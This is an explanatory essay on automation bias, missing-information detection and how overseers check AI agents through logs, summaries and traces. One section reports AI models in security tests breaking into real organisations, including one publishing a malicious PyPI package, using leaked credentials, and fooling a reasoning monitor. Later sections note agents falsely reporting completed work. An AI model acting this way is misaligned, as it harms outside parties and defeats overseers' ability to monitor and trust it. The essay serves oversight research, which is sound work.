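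Highlighting can make people miss things even when nothing is hidden or dimmed. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people look for targets hidden in simulated terrain while a display pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from unexpected, uncued ones. This drawback was smaller when the cue appeared on a hand-held display than when it appeared in front of the eyes.

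The value of a highlight also depends on how often it is right. In *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, Conejo (1998) tested people who had to match a target on a map to the view from an aircraft. The map highlighted the correct target only 60% of the time. Correct highlights did not significantly improve performance compared with no highlights, and wrong ones made it worse. Conejo recommends against highlighting targets unless the highlights are guaranteed to be accurate.

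That is too strict as a general rule, because a fairly reliable cue can help people even if its mistakes sometimes mislead them. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search for one object among 48 in a room, either unaided or with imperfect cues shown in a headset. The cues made searches faster and more accurate, but people sometimes followed them when they were wrong.

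### When an aid stays silent

An automatic alert is also a filter, because it marks only some events as worth attention. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked whether people miss more events when such an aid fails to flag them than when they have no aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

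Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%), even though the gauges and map showed both groups the same information. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

Yet the aid was useful overall. It raised the average score from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100, because students handled about 11 more of the 88 correctly announced events. The trade-off can be put in figures. Each correct announcement added 11.18/88, or about 0.13 correct responses. Each silent event lost 2.26/6, or about 0.38. If the aid had never given a wrong instruction, and students had relied on it just as much, it would have stopped being useful once it stayed silent for a share q of events, where

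0.13(1 − q) = 0.38q

This gives q ≈ 0.25. Students would probably have relied less on an aid that missed a quarter of events, so the real limit may be higher. The calculation also weights all events equally. If the aid tends to miss rare and dangerous events, it could do more harm than good even with a small q.

Misplaced trust does not fully explain the misses. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated that it announced only 81%, so they underestimated its reliability. In the worked incident with the filtered log, an ideal reasoner who knew about the filter avoided the mistake by checking the configuration history. The students also knew about their filter, but they still did not watch the gauges closely enough to catch the events it missed.

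Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives Skitka's explanations, which include the wish to save mental effort, a tendency to work less hard in a group, and deference to the computer as an authority. It also describes a simulation in which a cockpit system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

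Gersh, McKneely and Remington (2005) note that flight-deck automation reduced accidents overall, but that a new pattern of accidents emerged. Similarly, the students scored higher but made new mistakes. Such experiments do not show that automation makes flying less safe.

### Alarm floods

A display can also fail because it filters too little. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive traced it to liquid that kept flowing into a vessel after the vessel's outlet valve had closed, though the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds.

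Nobody can read, judge and act on alarms at that rate, so fewer alarms would have helped. But the operators also had a false reading for the critical valve, and removing alarms would not have corrected it. They needed to compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, and no single alarm shows that comparison.

*Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002) argues that it is hard to choose which alarms to drop because an item's importance depends on the other data and on the reader's goals and expectations. A low-flow alarm means nothing during a planned shutdown but may be the most important signal in the plant an hour later. A filter that ranks alarms one at a time, by type or severity, will therefore be wrong in some situations, however carefully its designer sets it.

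*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* adds that a pilot may have to recognise the significance of information for the flight before being able to identify it as relevant. The three levels therefore don't follow a strict order, because the pilot needs some comprehension to know what to look at, even though comprehension depends on what the pilot has perceived.

### Whether lost awareness explains anything

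Dekker and Hollnagel reject much of this vocabulary. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), they argue that terms such as complacency and loss of situation awareness rename an error without breaking it down into testable mechanisms. After an accident, an investigator can always find something important that the crew did not know. Calling this a loss of awareness only restates the difference between what the investigator knows now and what the crew knew then. The explanation is also circular if the accident is the evidence that awareness was lost.

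Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust as scientific concepts. They pointed out that researchers can measure awareness against the true state of a simulation, separately from how well the operator performs. An operator may know what is happening and still make a bad choice, or know very little and be lucky. Researchers can therefore test whether awareness predicts performance, which they could not do if awareness were only a label.

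The reply works for the freeze method because the experimenter chooses the questions before anything goes wrong. It is much weaker for classifications of past accidents. In the hospital study, the two experts knew how each case had ended. They agreed in 90% of cases on whether an error of awareness had occurred, but in only 66.9% on its level, which is moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The exact percentages for each level therefore deserve little weight. The aviation figures have a similar weakness because they also rely on judgements made after the event.

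The label is still popular. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Situationally Unaware*, US government researchers who examined 155 reports on air ambulance helicopters cited situational awareness more often than any other human factor. An operator can't tell from such a finding what to change, because poor awareness includes both failing to see the terrain and seeing a warning but discounting it, which call for different remedies. An agent's errors likewise call for different remedies depending on whether it never saw the information or saw it and discounted it.

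### What carries over to language models

The distinction between missing and unnoticed data transfers best to AI agents. An omission error corresponds to missing data. Unnoticed data have a looser counterpart, because a model processes all the text in its context. It can still give a passage too little weight to affect the answer, as the experiments on distractors showed.

Dimming has no direct counterpart for an AI agent, because text is either in its context or not. A placeholder that names the removed output comes closest, but it resembles the dot on the military map more than the dimmed aircraft, since the agent can see that something is there but must act to read it. The Navy results are therefore weak evidence that agents will spot-check what a harness has masked.

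Skitka's explanations are about people. A model does not tire or loaf, but it may learn from training that a monitoring tool is usually right. A simple test would be to give some agents a log and a tool that flags problems in it but does not flag a few faults visible there, then compare how often they miss those faults with how often agents that have only the log do. Until someone runs such a test, the 41% is a reason for concern about agents but can't be used to estimate how often they would fail.

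The freeze method works better on models than on people. A researcher can copy a run at any point and question the copy without disturbing the original. The researcher can also edit the evidence in the copy and see whether the next action changes, which nobody can do with a pilot. Anthropic used both techniques after its models broke into real computer systems.

### Evidence that a model saw and discounted

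Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation as too generous.

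In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model planned to publish a package with harmful code on PyPI, the main public source for Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run getting past PyPI's registration checks. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

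Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. When researchers showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies classed 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

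This comparison is not quite fair to the model. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access. A reader who has good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence than one who does not. But the evidence should also add up. Suppose the model starts 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each sign of reality is four times as likely to appear on the real internet. After n independent signs, the odds are

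real : simulated = 4ⁿ : 99

One sign raises the probability that the internet is real to only about 4%, but five raise it to 91%. The signs in the incident were not fully independent, since a very elaborate simulation would produce many of them together, but the run lasted more than 1,800 actions. An agent that weighs each sign separately against its original belief and explains it away will never change its mind, however many it sees.

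Anthropic researchers used their own version of the freeze method to trace how this developed. They paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package. By then the context had been compacted once. After a second compaction, near action 1,690, the figure jumped to about 40%. Two compactions are too few to establish a pattern, but the jumps suggest that rewriting the history can change what a model will say about its situation, in either direction.

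The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. When the question described the reply as a private note that operators would not see, the share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Such answers are therefore not a reliable measure of what the model believes.

Better evidence changed the model's words more than its actions. Researchers returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, with or without the added signs. The model's comprehension improved, at least in what it wrote. The remaining failure was in its decision, which Endsley's levels do not cover, so this part was not a loss of situation awareness. Similarly,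 the pilots knew that one message could not establish a fire but shut down the engine anyway.

Two other changes did affect the model's behavior. When researchers added one line telling the model that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated one. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction it has just obeyed.

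In the other incidents, the models went wrong at different points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the two shared a name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether its internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. When researchers gave it a command for ending a task that a fault had made impossible, it always gave up within four turns of losing its original target.

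Showing these models more of their surroundings would therefore have done little by itself. They did better with an explicit statement of the one fact that mattered, a recent reminder of the rules, or a permitted way to stop. The harness could have supplied all three by adding only a few lines to the context.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents it was tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

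## Noticing that something is missing

An agent that can recover lost material with a single command still needs a reason to run it. It may not know that anything is missing, or it may know there is a gap but not what was in it. It may also know what was in the gap but not see why it matters. In the online shop's log, the placeholder "8 lines omitted" shows that there is a gap. The agent can reread those lines to find the cut in database connections, but it must also connect the cut with the timeouts to see why it matters.

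*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why gaps are harder to find than wrong entries. A reviewer who can judge perfectly whether any given item belongs on a list can find every wrong entry by testing each one, but has to think of a missing item before testing it. If the reviewer knows that the list should have twelve entries, they can tell that a list of ten is two short, but not which two are missing. Without a count or some other proof of completeness, the reviewer can rule out a gap only by testing every possible item. This is true of people and programs as well as language models.

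### Finding deleted lines

Language models may have an additional difficulty noticing missing text. Attention scores each token in the context by its key, a set of numbers computed for that token. Deleted text has no key, so attention cannot focus on it. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *AbsenceBench*, after giving 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asking them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to software). The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens.

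They scored the answers with F1, which reaches 100% only if the model lists every missing line and nothing else:

F1 = 2 × missing lines correctly listed / (all lines listed + all lines missing)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, averaged 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on pull requests.

Models were much better at finding insertions than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted Harry Potter text instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. The same models scored between 29.0% and 73.5% on omissions from the same kinds of document. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in code even to a reader who has never seen the original, while a deleted line can be found only by comparing the two versions.

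Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest that after a long deletion, a model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that survived, whereas scattered deletions keep interrupting it. The scoring may also contribute, because the same number of wrong answers lowers the score more when fewer lines are missing. A model that finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists four others scores 2 × 32/(36 + 40) = 84% when 40 lines are missing, but 2 × 4/(8 + 5) = 62% when five are. Either way, the result is discouraging for an agent whose log lacks a single important line.

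To test the explanation based on attention, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The table gives F1 scores for two of the original models with and without these placeholders, and for a newer model without them:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 45.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, gaps marked | 50.4% | 59.2% | 46.8% |
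| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gaps marked | 87.4% | 97.7% | 64.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% |

The placeholders helped a lot, as the explanation predicts, but they would help any reader because they show where each gap is and how many there are. A row of ten underscores helped less than the words did, so the marker's meaning matters as well as its presence.

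*Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning evaluations reproducible, repeated the benchmark and is the source of the last row. The benchmark's own website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original 14 models. These scores show that a model built on attention can find nearly every missing line in a poem when it has both versions. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, so they do not establish what 2026 models can do.

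Pull requests remained difficult, partly because the model had to know which lines counted. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 44.7% to 23.4% with a more general prompt that did not direct it to the changed lines. Anyone who has both versions can find every deletion with an ordinary file-comparison program, but an agent working from a compacted history usually has only the shortened version.

### Model judges and missing facts

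An overseer is less likely to have two versions of the same text than a long source and a short account of it, such as an agent's trace and its final report. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI scribes draft notes from recorded consultations and a second model, the judge, compares each note with the transcript. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they released their data and prompts.

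The researchers built 500 pairs of notes from acted, simulated and invented consultations. One note in each pair contained every fact on a checked list drawn from the transcript. The other lacked one fact (298 pairs) or contained one added or altered fact (202 pairs). Removing a fact completely was hard, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed a panel of checking models. The rest failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

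Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices. The judge checked either only whether the note was faithful to the transcript or also whether it was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it judged each note either once or eight times. All the designs used the same GPT model, which had to answer without reasoning first.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In practice, a judge has no complete note to compare against, so the researchers also measured how often it flagged single notes. The design with the best discrimination flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference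 that could be due to chance.

A Gemini judge showed the same asymmetry, though its scores were higher. When it gave a single score for faithfulness and completeness, it flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of complete ones. How badly a judge does on single notes therefore depends partly on the model.

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies:

- Asking about completeness raised paired discrimination by about 0.05 on average, but judges then flagged more notes of both kinds.
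- Using scores instead of yes-or-no answers also added about 0.05, but judges then flagged fewer notes of both kinds.
- Judging each note eight times added about 0.04.
- An explicit instruction to report omissions raised one judge's detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%. Its false alarms did not increase, but it already flagged 12.1% of complete notes.
- GEPA, a program that has a model rewrite a prompt after reviewing its mistakes, produced no gain that held up on new consultations.

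Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-5.1 to correct lists of words. Each list was supposed to contain every word, out of 15 shown, that satisfied a simple rule such as having a double letter. The model removed 94.3% of the wrong words that the researchers had planted and restored 63.6% of the right ones they had taken out. But it also removed words from 64.0% of the lists that were already correct and added words to 54.4% of them. Because a model can achieve a high detection rate simply by making many changes, these false alarm rates should be subtracted. That leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points may be due to chance.

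When the same researchers had three small Qwen models write a program for such a rule, the programs selected almost exactly the right words (F1 of at least 0.978). The models scored only 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words themselves. If a rule defines what a complete record contains, such as one result for every tool call, a program should therefore check the record.

### Checking one fact at a time

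No such rule defines a complete medical note, but the transcript can supply the facts to look for. Both methods that worked for Fox and colleagues replace the open-ended question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts.

The first method is a pipeline. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes doubtful entries and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

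The second method is a single prompt that GEPA wrote in an early search. It tells the judge to list the facts and check them one by one. The prompt failed at first because the judge had no room to carry out the instruction, but it worked when the judge had a larger allowance for reasoning.

These are the results for single notes, with three other judges for comparison:

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
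|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, including completeness, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, including completeness, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| About 62 ungraded facts, flagging any that the note does not fully cover | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pipeline, flagging any absent critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt detects more omissions and costs about a tenth as much per note, but it outputs only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so the reader can check it. However, the pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, because adding false content doesn't remove any of the listed facts. It needs a second judge to catch inventions.

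A separate test shows that the list alone is not enough. When the researchers added the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. Averaging such verdicts loses much of the benefit because, with about 38 facts, one omission changes the average by less than three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between notes.

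In the third row of the table, the judge treated every gap as important. It flagged nearly all the notes, because no sensible note contains everything said in a consultation. But importance is hard to grade. Two models grading the same details agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18), although a written rubric raised agreement between two graders to 0.66. A physician on the research team reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had treated as critical. The physician judged all ten to be clinically relevant, but agreed that only one was critical at first, and that six were after considering more context.

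Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is gone but the note still mentions the fact elsewhere. For example, a finding may be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still refers to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. These omissions can still matter, because in 55 of the 61 pairs built this way, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so someone who read only the expected section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

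The rates also changed on notes from commercial scribes, where the pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of notes in which earlier checks had found none. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier checks missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A company that adopts either method therefore has to set the threshold using its own documents.

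### Physicians miss both kinds of error

Physicians in a 2025 study by Joshua Biro and others, by contrast, detected omissions and factual errors at similar rates. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. Fox and colleagues, who cite the study, put the detection rate at a quarter to a third for both types of error.

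The physicians were no better at finding omissions than the best automated methods, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. They caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates because they also missed most of the factual errors, which model judges catch fairly well. With only four flawed drafts, the study could have failed to detect a moderate difference between those rates. It still suggests that adding a human reviewer to a model judge will not by itself make omissions as likely to be caught as factual errors.

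### Guessing or abstaining

An agent that recognises a gap but can't fill it should sometimes decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and an abstention scores 0. An agent with probability p of being right gains by answering only if

p > k/(1 + k)

If a test counts only correct answers, there is no penalty for a wrong one and the agent should always guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, the agent should answer only when p is above 0.75. In the shop incident, an agent that knew about the log filter would put the probability of a database fault at 0.70 and abstain. An agent that thought the log was complete would put it at 0.98 and answer, for an expected score of 0.70 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.20. The agent therefore needs to know about the gap to judge well when to abstain.

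The drug-facts experiment and Chroma's tests showed that models differ in how readily they abstain, but the results do not establish how often current agents do so. Direct questions are also the easiest case. A question about a drug's dose names the missing item, so the model can check whether the summary contains it, whereas an agent gets no such cue when a rule has been lost.

Telling a model to flag whenever something might be missing is not a reliable solution. GPT-5.1 added words to more than half of the lists that were already complete, and the yes-or-no judges told to check completeness flagged about a third of the complete notes. An agent that behaved this way would keep stopping to ask for information it already had.

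### What marking a removal can achieve

A harness that marks everything it removes corrects one serious mistake, the belief that a filtered log is complete, but it does not solve the whole problem. Even with every gap marked and the original text available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9% on pull requests. An agent with a masked history is worse off because it has to fetch the original first. The search agent described earlier misdated a celebrity couple's separation despite the placeholders.

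A placeholder shows an agent where text was removed, but not whether reopening it is worthwhile. Suppose an agent's context contains 40 identical placeholders, each of which takes 2,000 tokens to reopen. The agent estimates a 30% chance that one of them hides the cause of a failure, and each is equally likely to be the one. Reopening all 40 would take 80,000 tokens, which is worthwhile only if finding the cause is worth more than 80,000/0.30, or about 267,000 tokens. It would also restore all the text that the harness had removed to prevent distraction.

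Now suppose one placeholder reads "12 lines of configuration changes, 14:00 to 14:05", and the agent estimates a 20% chance that it hides the cause. Reopening it is worthwhile if finding the cause is worth more than 2,000/0.20 = 10,000 tokens. The description changes the agent's estimate because it carries information scent. But whoever writes the description has to guess what the agent will need, just as a summariser does.

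Some omissions can't be marked. A harness that deletes a block of text can identify exactly what it removed, but a model's summary has no specific gaps to mark, and the model may not have tracked what it left out. A program also can't mark log messages that it never wrote.

Before discarding the full history, a harness could check the summary fact by fact. It could list the rules, decisions and unfinished steps in the history, then check whether each one appears in the summary. The results on medical notes suggest that this would catch some omissions but miss many, since even the single prompt failed to flag 63% of the notes with a missing fact.

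## Overseeability: checking an agent through records and summaries

Checking a summary before the harness discards the history protects the agent's next decision. An overseer usually arrives later, sometimes after the damage, and has to work from whatever the harness stored. Overseeability is how well the overseer can use that material to answer three questions:

- What did the agent do?
- What could it see when it did it?
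- Was the act right, given what it could see?

Suppose a customer-service agent refunds $400 at 15:20. Company policy, which the agent read at 14:05, requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200. The action log lists every call the agent made, including these two. But at 15:00, the harness compacted the agent's history into a summary. If the summary kept the rule, the agent broke a rule it could see. If the summary dropped the rule, the agent made an omission error. If the summary changed "needs approval" to "approved", the agent acted reasonably on a false record. The action log is the same in all three cases, but the company would need to fix a different thing in each.

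The case also shows that a wrong outcome does not prove the agent decided badly. Paying the refund broke the policy, but an agent that trusted a false summary had no reason to withhold it.

Sometimes a record doesn't establish what the agent did. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched a public collection of failed runs that includes 58 by Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by an "orchestrator". In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these 25 failures. Some of that blame may be fair, since an agent can make a serious mistake before the filter blocks a call.

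### Reconstructing a past context

To find out what an agent could see at step t, an overseer has to repeat what the harness did:

context(t) = instructions + latest summary + F(events since that summary)

F is the filter, such as a rule that masks old observations. The formula shows what the record must keep:

- **The raw observations**, as they arrived, with their times.
- **The filter, with its version and settings.** Masking all but the last ten observations and masking all but the last five produce different contexts from the same history.
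- **Each summary, word for word**, with the time it took effect and the messages it replaced.
- **The instructions and tool descriptions** in force at the time.

An investigator can reproduce a fixed rule's output from its version and settings, but a summariser can write something different each time it runs. In the staged inbox experiment, only some of the summaries kept the instruction to wait, so an investigator who generated a new summary could easily be wrong about whether the original had kept it.

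A simpler method is to store the whole prompt at every step. If the context grows by 1,800 tokens per step for 100 steps, the prompts total 1,800 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 9.1 million tokens, compared with 180,000 for the events alone. Most of this is repetition, which a harness can avoid by storing only the changes between prompts. Even with the repetition, the prompts take up only about 36 megabytes as plain text, so storage cost is a weak reason not to record an important run.

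Some software already keeps the full record separate from what the model sees. In Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compaction changes only the model's input, and the agent retains the full message history, according to the documentation page *Compaction*. One compaction method keeps the three latest tool results and the thinking from the latest turn, and an overseer can reproduce this selection exactly from the history.

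Inspect can also give the agent a memory tool and warn it to save important notes to files before compaction. The agent can reread these files later, so they affect the information it has. A complete record would include every version of each file, because the agent may overwrite a note after acting on it.

When the model provider does the filtering, the developer's copy of the conversation can differ from what the model saw. A developer who uses Anthropic's server-side clearing of tool results therefore needs to log the clearing settings as well as the messages sent.

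### Readable and opaque compaction

A saved summary helps an overseer only if they can read it. OpenAI's guide to compaction describes an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next request and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Automatic compaction can also store in this item the descriptions of tools that the developer added during the conversation, so the item may hide part of what the agent could do.

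The rest of the compacted context can remain readable. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service keeps all earlier user messages word for word and replaces the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. In the refund case, the agent had read the policy through a tool, so an overseer could read the customer's request but not what the agent had retained of the policy.

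OpenAI's guide also suggests that developers keep later requests small and fast by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. This is harmless if the developer has stored the old messages elsewhere. But many simple programs use one list of messages as both the next request and the log, so following this advice would delete their only readable record of the earlier messages.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a summary that Claude writes on the server. Developers can replace the default summarising prompt, keep recent turns word for word, or run their own summariser. The overview does not state whether developers can read the block the server returns, though a summary written from a developer's own prompt is presumably ordinary text. Developers who run their own summariser can read its output.

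Testers can easily overlook this choice. Inspect's recommended setting uses the provider's own compaction where it exists and an ordinary summary elsewhere. A tester who accepts this setting with an OpenAI model will have a complete history of the run but no readable copy of the state the model worked from.

An overseer can still probe an encrypted item by sending it back to the model with a question, such as whether refunds above $200 need approval. This resembles the freeze method from research on situation awareness and has a similar weakness. The answer shows what the model can report when asked about the rule, but nobody asked the agent about it at 15:20. The overseer also has to think of the rule before asking about it.

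Privacy arrangements can leave the developer with the only record. Anthropic's *Compaction*, another documentation page, explains that Anthropic does not store data sent through the feature after returning the response for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. That protects confidential material, but nobody can get the missing history from the provider after an incident.

### Legal duties

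The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on them too much, and stop them.

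The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 12 requires logging events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it does not mention contexts or summaries. A company could therefore log every refund and still leave an investigator unable to tell whether the policy was in the agent's context. Regulators might decide that a compaction is a relevant event, but the text is unclear on this.

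### What people notice in a trace

A complete record is too long for most people to read, so the overseer also works from a curated view. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several such views in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that lists a web-browsing agent's steps with summaries and screenshots.

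In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and found the trace long and repetitive. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then got the correct answer.

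The trace could also be wrong. One participant believed its report that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The tasks also differed between designs, which may explain part of the difference.

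Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show the agent visiting the right page but not misreading the price there.

For the third study, the researchers combined the full trace with a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong:

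| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new display did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Their averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they found errors faster with the new one but didn't find more of them. The four-point gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display. With so few people, the time saving could also be due to chance, and the statistical evidence that confidence rose is only just strong enough to rule out chance.

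The display may have raised confidence because it marked each completed requirement with a green tick. The researchers added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's account, so requirements the agent had falsely reported as met also got ticks. A summary based on an agent's own account repeats the account's errors and makes them look checked.

### Passing checks and silent defects

Programmers have a better chance of checking an agent's work, because they can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers told participants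 in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants failed to fix the silent defect in 43 of the 71 cases with a usable result. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work needed further review.

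Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally rated their checking higher for the one they caught, by 0.93 points on average. A reviewer's account of how much checking they did may therefore be more useful than their confidence in the result.

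Experience helped too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with failed checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the pattern Dissanayake and colleagues found is worth testing again but doesn't reliably measure how quickly vigilance fades.

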